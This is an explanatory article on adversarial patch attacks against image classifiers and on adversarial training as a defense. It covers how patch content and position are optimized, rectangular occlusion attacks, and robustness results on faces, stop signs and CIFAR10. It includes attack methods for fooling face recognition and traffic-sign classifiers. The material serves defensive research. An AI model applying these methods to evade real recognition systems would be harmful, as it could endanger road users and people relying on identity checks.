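# Adversarial training of image classifiers on patches optimized in both position and content

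## What a patch attack is and how adversarial training answers it

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small contiguous block of pixels that an attacker pastes over part of an image to make the classifier return a wrong label. The attacker can give the pixels in the block any values but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Adversarial training is a defense in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) counted it among the few defenses that stronger attacks had not broken. Patches complicate this training because the developer has to divide computing time between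 optimizing the patch's position in the image and optimizing its content (the pixel values).

Most early work on fooling classifiers used changes spread over the whole image and too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead optimized a single visible sticker to make a classifier output a label they chose, whatever the image. At each optimization step, they pasted the sticker at a random position, size and angle. When a printed copy was placed next to a banana, the standard network VGG16 changed its prediction from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

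In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) fooled a classifier with a patch covering about 2% of the pixels. They computed it for one image and one position near a corner, and allowed pixel values outside the range that a real image can hold. Shifting this patch by a single pixel restored the original label. They computed a second patch at random positions on 100 images, and it worked across images and positions. Both teams fixed the patch's position in advance or drew it at random, rather than searching for the position that would raise the classifier's loss the most.

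### The patched image in symbols

Take an image $x$ with all its pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be an array of the same shape that holds the patch's content, and let $m$, the mask, be an array of zeros and ones, with ones where the patch lies. Then the patched image is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. A grey image of nine pixels with a 2×2 patch in its upper right corner is enough to show it:

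$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4&0.6\\0.3&0.5&0.7\\0.1&0.8&0.9\end{pmatrix},\quad m=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1&0\\0.5&0&1\\0.5&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad \tilde{x}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&1&0\\0.3&0&1\\0.1&0.8&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top middle pixel becomes $0\cdot 0.4 + 1\cdot 1 = 1$, and the bottom right pixel stays at $1\cdot 0.9 + 0\cdot 0.5 = 0.9$. The five entries of $\delta$ outside the mask have no effect. To move the patch one column left, the attacker shifts both the ones in $m$ and the four values of $\delta$ inside the mask.

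Some patch positions must be excluded, since a patch that covers the whole object hides it from people too. Karmon and colleagues kept their patches off the main object. Rao and colleagues, working with 32×32 images and 8×8 patches, did not let patches overlap the central 10×10 pixels. An 8×8 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 25 × 25 = 625 positions, of which 336 are allowed under their rule.

### What the attacker maximizes

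The usual measure of how wrong a classifier is on an image is the cross-entropy loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label $y$. At a probability of 90% the loss is about 0.11, and at 10% it is about 2.30. Write $f(\tilde{x};w)$ for the output of a classifier with weights $w$. The attacker, who cannot change the weights, solves

$$\max_{m,\,\delta}\; L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y\big).$$

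This attack is untargeted, so it succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand and optimizes for it. Brown and colleagues maximized the log-probability of the chosen label, while Karmon and colleagues raised its score and lowered the score of the current top label. Developers who train against patches mostly use untargeted attacks. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) explain in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that a defender who trains this way does not have to guess the attacker's goal.

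The maximization above also runs afresh for every image, so it yields an image-specific patch. A universal patch is one patch for many images. Brown and colleagues found theirs by maximizing an average,

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the chosen label and $A$ pastes the patch $p$ onto image $x$ at position $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$. The practical appeal is plain: the attacker can print the patch once without knowing what scene it will end up in. It costs area, though. By Karmon and colleagues' account, the patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the conditions tested, even with full access to the network.

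Image-specific patches are by definition harder to defend against than universal ones. For each image, the image-specific attack maximizes the loss over all allowed patches and positions, which include any universal patch with the same size and allowed pixel values. The best image-specific patch therefore gives a loss at least as high on every image. But real attacks only approximate this maximum, so a classifier that withstands the image-specific patches they find is not guaranteed to withstand a universal one.

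### Pixels follow a gradient, positions need a search

The gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ gives, for each pixel value in the patch, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the signs of these numbers. At each step it moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then brings back anything that has left the permitted range:

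$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\delta+\alpha\; m\odot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L)\big).$$

The attacker increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate; the name comes from descending on the negative loss. Suppose four patch pixels hold the values 0.50, 0.98, 0.03 and 0.40, their gradients are 0.8, 0.002, −1.5 and −0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The step gives 0.55, 1.03, −0.02 and 0.35, and clipping the out-of-range values gives 0.55, 1.00, 0.00 and 0.35. Before clipping, the first two pixels increased by the same amount, although the second's gradient was 400 times smaller. The attacker then runs the altered image through the network, computes new gradients and repeats, for tens or thousands of steps. For patches, the clipping range is the full range of a pixel. In the older setting of invisible changes, PGD instead keeps each pixel within a small distance $\epsilon$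 of its original value.

All this requires the network's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has minimal knowledge or none (perhaps only the ability to send queries and read the answers), and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. An attacker without the weights can optimize a patch on other networks, as Brown and colleagues did when they optimized one on four networks and tried it on a fifth. *PatchCleanser* (2021) also cites PatchAttack, which builds patches by reinforcement learning in the black-box setting. But a developer who trains a classifier always has its weights, so adversarial training can use white-box attacks, which NIST considers worth studying because they test a system against the worst case.

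Gradient steps don't work for the patch's position, because a step on $m$ would produce entries like 0.3, which describe a half-transparent smear and not an opaque square that has moved a little. The attacker instead has to choose two whole numbers, the row and column of the patch's upper left corner. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) describes this as an integer programming problem and as NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For one patch on one small image, though, a computer can try all 625 positions. The difficulty is that the worst position and the worst pixels depend on each other, so a thorough search needs a full PGD run at every position. At 25 steps per run, that takes 15,625 forward and backward passes through the network for one image, compared with 25 at a single position,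 and the search would have to be repeated for every attacked image each time it comes up in training.

Attacks therefore take shortcuts when searching for a patch's position and content. Wu and colleagues' rectangular occlusion attack first finds where a plain grey rectangle does the most harm, then optimizes the pixels inside it. Rao and colleagues move the patch slightly between pixel updates. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a black-box attack that replaces gradients with random trial changes and, in its untargeted form, makes four changes to the content for each change of position. The targeted form changes position even less often, partly because there are fewer positions than contents to choose from. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on vision-language models through infrared images, also starts with a grey patch. It tries the patch at a set of places along the image border, keeps the place where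 it does the most harm, and optimizes the content there. Wang and Wang's attack instead looks nearby for the position where the current patch is least effective and improves the patch there, so that the finished patch will work wherever someone places it.

### What the defender minimizes

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one formula. With a patch as the permitted change it reads

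$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{m,\,\delta}\;L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that make the average loss small under the worst permitted attack. In practice the developer alternates between the two. With the weights fixed, PGD computes patches for a batch of training images. Then, with the patches fixed, the developer takes one ordinary gradient step on the weights, as though the patched images were normal training data. The next batch needs new patches, computed against the new weights. Rao and colleagues attack only half of each batch to protect accuracy on clean images. They use 25 attack steps in training, so each attacked image takes 25 passes through the network before the pass that updates the weights, plus the computation needed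 to search over positions.

Mądry and colleagues point out that if the inner maximum is exact and the loss is small, no permitted attack fools the classifier on those images, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. PGD does not find exact maxima, so a trained network has something weaker than this guarantee, and how much weaker has to be determined by experiment. The guarantee also covers only permitted attacks. Wu and colleagues took networks trained in this way against small changes over the whole image and attacked them with visible patterns, such as adversarial eyeglass frames on photographs of faces. The networks did poorly, though they held up much better against the small changes they had trained on. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training had solved a different problem from the one these attacks pose, which is the reason to include patches in the inner maximum.

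### Reading a robustness figure

Suppose a classifier mislabels 90 of 1,000 test images with no attack, and a patch attack makes it mislabel another 300. Its clean accuracy is 91%. Its robust test error, the share of images it gets wrong either clean or under attack, is 39%, so its robust accuracy is 61%. The definition of attack success rate varies. Wang and Wang divide by the whole set, which would give 30% here, while dividing by the 910 images classified correctly before the attack would give 33%. The rate also depends on what counts as success. When Karmon and colleagues tested their reusable patches, limited to valid pixel values, on 100 new images, the classifier predicted the attacker's chosen label with at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of attempts, predicted it at any confidence in 74.1%, and no longer predicted the original label in 78.9%.

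These numbers depend on the attack as well as the classifier. True robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every permitted patch, but nobody can check every patch. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains, for small perturbations, that a successful attack proves the classifier is not robust on an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Measured robust test error is a lower bound for the same reason. Taking more steps can strengthen an attack, as can random restarts, which repeat the attack from new random starting points and keep the worst result for each image.

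The number of attack steps can greatly change the measured error. Rao and colleagues trained a network on patches at random positions and then attacked it, again at random positions, on 1,000 test images from CIFAR10, a standard set of 32×32 color images in ten classes. With three restarts, robust test error was 16.4% at 10 attack steps and 16.8% at 50. It rose to 37.9% at 500 steps and 57.2% at 1,000, so stopping at 50 would have greatly underestimated the error.

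Restarts mattered as well. At 100 steps, going from 3 to 30 restarts raised the error from 18.1% to 33.0%. Mądry and colleagues had seen little sign of this for small changes over the whole image, where 100,000 random starts on the same picture ended at nearly the same loss. Patches may differ because their pixels can take any value, and because each restart at a random position also tries another place in the image, a crude form of position search. Restarts have occasionally made the difference outside patches too. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) mentions a defense that was broken only by PGD with 10,000 restarts.

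A robustness figure means little unless the attack used to measure it is known. For their main results, Rao and colleagues count an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly without a patch and after each of 33 attack runs, 30 with 100 steps and three with 1,000.

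## Rectangular occlusion attacks and the classifiers trained on them

Wu and colleagues started from three well-known attacks: the adversarial eyeglass frames that defeated whole-image adversarial training; a few stickers that make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign; and Brown and colleagues' patch. Each alters only a small region of the image and could pass for the ordinary clutter found on faces and road signs.

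Training against each object separately would require a new defense for every new object, so Wu and colleagues defined a single abstract attack to train on, the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA). The attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pixel values. ROA has no equivalent of Rao and colleagues' rule that keeps patches off the center, so on a face the rectangle may cover the eyes. Defense against occlusion attacks (DOA) is adversarial training with ROA as the attack. It assumes that a network trained to resist adversarial rectangles will also resist adversarial glasses, although glasses are not rectangular.

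### Choosing the position with a grey rectangle

ROA searches for the position with a grey rectangle before it optimizes any pixels, and Wu and colleagues give two versions of the search.

The exhaustive search works as follows:

1. Put a solid grey rectangle with its upper left corner at the corner of the image.
2. Run the image through the network and record the loss.
3. Move the rectangle by $S$ pixels (the stride) and repeat, until the whole image has had its turn, row by row.
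4. Keep the position with the highest loss.

In the notation of the previous section, with $m_{j,k}$ for the mask whose rectangle starts at row $jS$ and column $kS$, and $g$ for an all-grey array, the search solves

$$(j^*,k^*)=\arg\max_{j,k}\;L\big(f((1-m_{j,k})\odot x+m_{j,k}\odot g;\,w),\,y\big).$$

The search tests every position with a stride of 1 and one in 25 with a stride of 5. It needs no gradients, and a graphics card can process many grey-patched copies of the image at once.

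The gradient-based search avoids testing most of those copies. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the unpatched image, in one forward and one backward pass. For each candidate rectangle, it adds up the squared gradients of the pixels inside, then runs the grey test only on the $C$ rectangles with the largest sums.

Take a 3×3 image with a 2×2 rectangle, and suppose that the gradients are

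$$\nabla_x L=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.4&0\\0.2&0.5&0.1\\0.9&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rectangle fits in four places. The sum of squared gradients is $0.01+0.16+0.04+0.25=0.46$ at the upper left, 0.42 at the upper right, 1.10 at the lower left and 0.27 at the lower right. With $C=2$, the search tests grey rectangles at the lower left and the upper left. If the loss is higher at the upper left, the search selects that position, even though its gradient sum is less than half as large.

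The second test is there because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, while a grey rectangle changes its pixels by a lot. A large gradient sum only suggests that the network is sensitive to a region, so with a small $C$ the search may discard the position that the exhaustive search would have picked.

### Filling the rectangle, and what it all costs

Once the position is chosen, the mask stays fixed while PGD updates the pixels inside it. For face images, Wu and colleagues used either 30 steps of size 8 or 50 steps of size 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. Either is enough to take a pixel from grey to black or white.

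The choice of search mostly affects computing time. The face images measured 224×224 pixels, and the best-known version of the attack used a 100×50 rectangle, about 10% of the image. With a stride of 5, the exhaustive algorithm as printed loops over 44 rows and 44 columns, so it needs about 1,900 forward passes per image. Some of those rectangles extend past the edge of the image, and only 875 positions keep the rectangle wholly inside it. The gradient-based search with $C=30$ needs 31 forward passes and one backward pass.

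| Stage | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, stride 5, loops as printed | 1,936 | 0 |
| Exhaustive search, stride 5, 100×50 rectangle wholly inside the image | 875 | 0 |
| Gradient-based search, $C=30$ | 31 | 1 |
| PGD inside the rectangle, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |

If a backward pass takes about as much computing as a forward pass, the exhaustive search as printed spends 95% of its computing on the position and 5% on the pixels. With the gradient-based search, the total is some 15 times smaller, and the position takes about a quarter of it. Even the exhaustive search takes far less computing than running PGD at every position, which would require 43,750 forward and backward passes per image for 875 positions and 50 steps. On 32×32 images, each pass takes much less computing and a 7×7 rectangle fits in only 676 places. The computing needed for the search is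 mainly a problem at full ImageNet size, and other researchers later replaced the search with a trained generator.

Wu and colleagues took a network already trained on clean images and fine-tuned it on ROA images for five passes over the training set.

### The results on faces and stop signs

Wu and colleagues compared DOA with the two defenses they considered the most scalable and effective at the time, both designed for small changes spread over many pixels. The first is adversarial training against such changes, including a variant called curriculum adversarial training, in which the attack gets stronger during training. The second is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added to each and returns the most common label.

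The face task had ten identities and 470 test images. Against the eyeglass frames, DOA did far better than the best variant of either older defense. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the original paper, put the improvement on this network at 80%. The gradient-based search produced slightly less robustness than the exhaustive one. The shape of the training rectangle hardly mattered, provided that PGD ran for enough steps, and a 70×70 square did about as well as a 100×50 rectangle of similar area. These results mildly support training on rectangles, but the task is small, and a network that has to tell apart only ten faces can probably do so from whatever part of the face the attacker leaves uncovered.

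For the stop signs, Wu and colleagues used 32×32 images and trained on rectangles covering about 5% of the image. Here shape did matter, and the 7×7 square worked much better than a 10×5 rectangle of nearly the same area. The attack optimized stickers at fixed places on 40 images of stop signs. After 1,000 attack steps, the networks still labeled this share of the 40 images correctly:

| Network | Accuracy after 1,000 attack steps |
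|---|---|
| Clean model, no defense | 25% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 62.5% |
| DOA with gradient-based search | 84% |
| DOA with exhaustive search | 90.5% |

Each of the 40 images accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so 84% and 90.5% must be averages over repeated runs. Randomized smoothing and the better DOA network differ by about 11 images, which is hard to attribute to chance. The two DOA networks differ by fewer than three images. That difference is in the expected direction and agrees with the results on faces, but it is weak evidence.

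The 40 images also all show the same kind of sign, so they don't reveal how much the defense reduces accuracy across traffic signs in general. On the full validation set, accuracy without any attack fell from 98.69% for the clean model to 92.51% for DOA with exhaustive search. The error rate rose from 1.31% to 7.49%, nearly six times as high. An operator who expects attacks on stop signs might accept this, but the tradeoff looks much worse for a car that meets thousands of unaltered signs for every altered one.

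DOA gave little protection against PGD attacks that make small changes over the whole image. Wu and colleagues had expected this, since DOA is designed for attackers who alter only a small part of the scene. Training on whole-image perturbations likewise failed against eyeglass-frame attacks.

### Patches of growing size

Wu and colleagues also attacked both tasks with adversarial patches of varying size. On the faces, the patches began to seriously reduce the older defenses' accuracy when they covered around 10% of the image. DOA held up much better, but it also lost accuracy when the patches covered 20–25%. Some loss is unsurprising, because patches of that size cover two to two and a half times the area of the rectangle DOA trained on for faces, and four to five times the area for traffic signs. A developer has to choose the rectangle's size before training, and an attacker can use a larger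 patch.

In some of these patch tests, the network trained with gradient-based search did better than the one trained with exhaustive search. This should not happen if exhaustive search finds harder positions and training on harder positions makes a network more robust. The simplest explanation is noise, since training runs vary and the differences between the searches are small enough to be hidden by that variation.

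Another possible explanation is that the exhaustive search tests locations only with a grey rectangle. A grey rectangle can hide evidence for the right label, while an optimized one can also add evidence for a wrong label, so the two may work best in different places. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a grey rectangle raises the loss to 1.5 over the eyes and 0.9 on the cheek, but that after PGD the losses are 3.0 over the eyes and 4.0 on the cheek. Both versions of ROA would choose the eyes and miss the stronger attack. If this happens often, a more thorough grey search would do little to strengthen the attack. Letting the patch move while its pixels change, as Rao and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

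### Other networks, other objects

Wu and colleagues call DOA the first effective generic defense against attacks of this kind. Researchers in face recognition have since tried it on other networks and objects, with mixed results.

Tong and colleagues retrained five face recognition networks with DOA, using 100 people instead of ten and keeping one test photo per person. They ran three attacks, which used the eyeglass frames, rectangular stickers on the cheeks and forehead that covered about 20% of the image, and face masks. For the masks, the attacker controls only a coarse 16×8 grid of colors, because fine patterns don't print well on cloth. Each attack ran for 200 steps with unrestricted pixel values and counted as successful if the network no longer recognized the right person. Before any defense, all three attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time on all five networks when the attacker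 had full knowledge of the network.

After DOA, face masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. VGGFace, from the same family as the network in the original experiments, kept an accuracy above 70% against glasses and stickers but remained very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, DOA cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers. Masks hide a large part of the face, but an object's size alone doesn't predict how well DOA protects against it, which also depends on the network's architecture.

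The tests in *RADAP* (2023) are harsher on DOA. They again used 100 people, with 112×112 images and a network called MobileFaceNet. The attack was PGD with 100 steps, by default limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is a weaker attack than one with free choice of pixels. All numbers are accuracies in percent:

| Attack | No defense | DOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.43 | 80.07 |
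| Eyeglasses | 0.00 | 3.15 |
| Stickers | 0.04 | 24.58 |
| Respirator mask | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Random rectangles | 14.12 | 30.77 |
| Random irregular shapes | 5.51 | 12.47 |

DOA lowered accuracy on clean images by more than nine points and raised it by only about three points against eyeglasses, where its earlier results had looked strong. Its largest gains came against stickers and random rectangles, the shapes closest to its training attack, but accuracy against those still stayed below a third. The DOA network was somewhat more accurate against three further attacks, which *RADAP* presents as stronger than PGD, than against PGD itself, so they don't change these findings.

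DOA added 80 points in one laboratory and three in another. The number of people doesn't explain the difference, since VGGFace held up against glasses with 100 people too. The network might explain it, because MobileFaceNet is compact, and Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training does. Tuning could also explain it. *RADAP* proposes a rival defense, which locates the patch and masks it out and which scored above 90% against the glasses, and people rarely work as hard on a baseline as on their own method. Nobody has tested these explanations by running the same code and the same attack on a range of network sizes.

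Researchers comparing patch defenses still usually use DOA to represent adversarial training. Wu and colleagues published trained models for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 for such comparisons. In face recognition, *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) used DOA as a baseline by fine-tuning a standard network with the original paper's default settings and a rectangle scaled to the image size.

### Tests in which the attacker looks for the position

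DOA trains on rectangles at positions chosen to do harm, but none of the attacks that Wu and colleagues used to test it searches for a position. The eyeglass frames and stop sign stickers have fixed places, and the patches are placed at random. The results show how well training on searched rectangles carries over to objects with a given position, but they don't directly measure robustness to an attacker who searches for the network's weakest spot. The face recognition tests in *FACESEC* have the same limitation, because the glasses, stickers and masks all have fixed places.

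An obvious remedy is to use ROA itself as a test attack. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, did that while working on a different problem. Their classifiers have to recognize a few known classes and also flag images from classes that were absent in training, which is what "open-set" means. They used six known classes from CIFAR10 and 20 from Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, and averaged over three random choices of classes. The accuracies on the known classes, in percent, were:

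| Network | CIFAR10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, no attack | 93.12 | 56.80 |
| No defense, under ROA | 32.93 | 12.79 |
| Adversarial training, under ROA | 87.48 | 60.25 |
| Shao and colleagues' full method, under ROA | 89.61 | 63.77 |

The attack also reduced the undefended CIFAR10 network's ability to flag unknown classes almost to the level of guessing. Its score fell from 81.20 to 54.08, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adversarial training brought the score back up to 76.35.

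The "adversarial training" network loses fewer than six points to an attack that searches for its position, but it is unclear what the network was trained on. Shao and colleagues describe only two training attacks, PGD with five small steps and the one-step fast gradient sign method, and both change the whole image. If the network saw only those, its 87.48% accuracy conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding that whole-image training does little against occlusion. If it was retrained on ROA, it is in effect a DOA network and the conflict disappears. Shao and colleagues don't say which they did. For ROA, they also omit the size of the rectangle, the search method and the number of PGD steps.

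The Tiny ImageNet column is also odd because the adversarially trained network does better under attack than the undefended network does on clean images. This could be chance, since the spread over the three choices of classes is about as large as the difference. The training may also have helped the network generalize from a small data set, or the attack may have been weak. Whatever the reason, these numbers aren't evidence that DOA withstands an attack that searches for the best position.

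*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) describes an attack on face recognition that optimizes a patch's position and pixels together. Adversarial training on patches from this attack changed its success rate only slightly. Unlike DOA, however, the training as described used patches computed against the original network and did not recompute them as the weights changed.

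## Moving the patch while optimizing its pixels: CIFAR10 and traffic signs

ROA chooses the patch's position before optimizing its pixels. Rao and colleagues instead start the patch at a random position and, after every pixel update, test whether a short move would raise the loss further. They trained one classifier on patches that move this way and others on patches that stay where they start, with the same network, data, patch size and number of pixel steps. Apart from random variation between training runs, any difference between these classifiers should come from how the attack chose the position during training.

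According to the project page, *adversarial patch training*, a stronger attack during adversarial training should produce a more robust network. The attack therefore uses image-specific, untargeted patches and optimizes their position as well as their content.

### One step of the attack

Each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Run the patched image through the network and record the loss.
2. Update the patch's content with one PGD step.
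3. Shift the updated patch, content included, by 2 pixels in each candidate direction, and run each shifted version through the network.
4. If the best shifted version has a higher loss than the one recorded in part 1, leave the patch there. Otherwise return it to its old position.

With $D$ for the set of candidate directions, and $m_d$ and $\delta_d$ for the mask and content shifted in direction $d$, the attacker picks

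$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\in D}\;L\big(f((1-m_d)\odot x+m_d\odot\delta_d;\,w),\,y\big).$$

In the full search, $D$ contains up, down, left and right, so each step needs four extra forward passes. A faster version draws one direction at random and needs only one extra pass per step. After the last step, the attacker keeps the patch with the highest loss from all the steps.

The four extra passes each test one direction, which leaves none for measuring the updated patch at its old position. The attack therefore seems to compare each move with the loss from before the pixel update. Since the pixel update usually raises the loss by itself, the attacker may accept a move that did nothing useful, or even one slightly worse than staying put. Rao and colleagues call this rough search a simple heuristic.

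The full search can also fail to move a patch next to the center of the image, where patches are not allowed, even when a permitted move would raise the loss. Suppose that a patch lies just above the forbidden area, with its upper left corner in row 3 and column 12, counting from 0. The recorded loss is 1.20, and shifting the patch gives 1.15 for up, 1.60 for down, 1.35 for left and 1.28 for right (the numbers are invented). The full search picks down, but that would move the patch into the forbidden area, so the patch stays where it is. As printed, the algorithm doesn't then try left. The search that tries one random direction would have moved the patch if it had drawn left.

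*Sparse-RS* calls this attack LOAP (location-optimized adversarial patches) and runs the released code with 1,000 steps and moves of 5 pixels. In its black-box version, where the attacker must estimate gradients by querying the network, it tests only one direction per step to leave more queries for estimating the gradient. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* classes the method as alternating optimization and reports that updating position and content together works better. But that comparison also replaced exact gradients with estimates, so it is weak evidence about which method would be better for training, where exact gradients are available.

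### Where the patch may go

The 8×8 patch covers 6.25% of a 32×32 image. Ecosyste.ms' *adversarial-patch-training* reproduces the instructions for the released code, in which the forbidden 10×10 area in the center spans rows 11–20 and columns 11–20.

A patch that starts in row $r$ covers rows $r$ to $r+7$, so it shares a row with the central area if $r$ is anywhere from 4 to 20. That gives 17 starting rows, and there are also 17 starting columns. The patch overlaps the central area only if it shares both a row and a column with it, which rules out $17\times 17=289$ of the 625 positions and leaves 336.

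A single run of the attack can't reach all 336 allowed positions. Each move is 2 pixels long, so a patch that starts in an odd-numbered row stays in odd-numbered rows, and the same is true of columns. The positions therefore fall into four groups of 80, 84, 84 and 88, and a run stays in the group it started in. Random restarts make up for this in testing, since 33 starts will almost certainly include all four groups. In training, an image gets only one run each time it is attacked, but it is attacked many times over the 200 passes, with a new starting position each time.

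The rule about the center matters more, because it removes 46% of all positions from both training and testing. In many photographs the object is in the middle, and a sticker on an object, like those Wu and colleagues tested on stop signs, is at least as realistic as one next to it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) provides some evidence that patches on the object do more harm. Kimhi and colleagues took a ready-made universal patch covering 5% of a 224×224 image and placed it where a separate segmentation network, which labels each pixel as object or background, was most confident of seeing an object. The patch then fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 46% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 39% at random positions. The patch's content was not recomputed for each image and the object need not have been in the middle,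 so this doesn't show what Rao and colleagues' attack would have found in the center. It does suggest that the positions they left out are no less harmful than the ones they kept.

The ban also affects how large a patch can usefully be. When Rao and colleagues tried different sizes against an undefended network, the error rose with patch size and leveled off on CIFAR10 at about 8×8, which is why they chose that size. On traffic signs the error dropped slightly at 11×11, and they suspected that large patches have too little room to move. The number of available positions supports this explanation, since the ban excludes 400 of the 484 positions where an 11×11 patch fits and leaves a thin ring of 84 along the edge of the image.

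### The training objective and the six models

Since only half of each batch of 100 images gets a patch, the developer in effect minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$\min_{w}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{m,\,\delta}\;L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),y)\big]\Big\}.$$

The left term is the adversarial training objective from before, and the right term is the ordinary training objective. In work on small changes over the whole image, mixing in clean images recovers some, but not all, of the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

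Rao and colleagues used ResNet-20, a small, 20-layer version of a widely used network design. They trained every model from scratch for 200 passes over the training images, with a learning rate that started at 0.075 and shrank by 5% after each pass. Besides CIFAR10, they used part of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), with 35,600 training images and 1,273 test images of signs in 43 classes. They randomly mirrored training images only for CIFAR10, presumably because mirroring a sign can change its meaning.

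They built four attacks, whose names start with AP, and trained a model on each, with names that start with AT:

- AP-Fixed keeps the patch in row 3 and column 3, so that its lower right pixel almost touches the corner of the forbidden area.
- AP-Rand draws a random position and keeps it.
- AP-RandLO starts at random and tests one random direction per step ("LO" for location optimization).
- AP-FullLO starts at random and tests all four directions per step.

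In training, each attack runs once for 25 steps. According to the code's instructions, each step changes a pixel value by 0.1 in training and 0.05 in testing, so a pixel can go from black to white in 10 training steps or 20 test steps.

There are two other baselines: "Normal", which is trained without patches, and "Occlusion", which is trained on patches with random positions and content to test whether covering parts of the image is enough. The commands on Ecosyste.ms train the Occlusion model by running the AP-Rand attack for a single step, so its patches can differ from random noise by at most a tenth of the pixel range.

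### Robust test error on CIFAR10

The attacks in the test, with 33 runs per image, were much stronger than the single run in training. On the first 1,000 CIFAR10 test images, the robust test errors in percent were:

| Model | AP-Fixed (fixed position) | AP-Rand (random position) | AP-RandLO (one-direction search) | AP-FullLO (four-direction search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
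| Occlusion | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| AT-Fixed | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| AT-Rand | 51.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| AT-RandLO | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| AT-FullLO | 27.9 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Training on patches with random content gives almost no protection here. Under the four-direction attack, AP-FullLO, the occlusion model fails on 999 of 1,000 images and the normal model fails on all of them. Training on optimized patches helps, and it helps more if the patches appear in varied positions. Error under AP-FullLO falls from 85.1% for AT-Fixed to 63.3% for AT-Rand, and using the four-direction search in training lowers it by another 18 points.

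The one-direction search gave almost no improvement, since 62.8% and 63.3% differ by five of the 1,000 test images. It is odd that testing four directions per step instead gave an improvement of 182 images. One possible reason is that the one-direction search moves the patch less often, so that after 25 steps the patch is still close to where it started and the training is close to AT-Rand's. Another is chance, because Rao and colleagues trained one model per attack, and two runs of adversarial training with different random starts can give somewhat different results. Testing on 1,000 images adds an uncertainty of about three points either way at this level of error. The 18-point gap is therefore too large to come from the choice of test images, but it's impossible to tell from these numbers how much of it would remain over, for example, five repeated training runs. The gap also isn't purely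 an effect of position, because AT-Rand overtakes AT-FullLO if the extra computing goes into more pixel steps instead.

AT-Fixed trained only on patches in row 3 and column 3, yet its error on patches in that position is 63.4%, more than twice AT-FullLO's 27.9%. This is surprising, because a network trained on a single position should defend that position better. AT-Fixed probably learned to withstand the kind of patch that 25 steps produce there and has little defense against the patches that longer attacks find. Against an attack with 50 steps and three restarts, its error there was only 12.7%. Patches that appear in many positions, with content suited to each, give the network fewer regularities to exploit, so it has to learn a more general defense.

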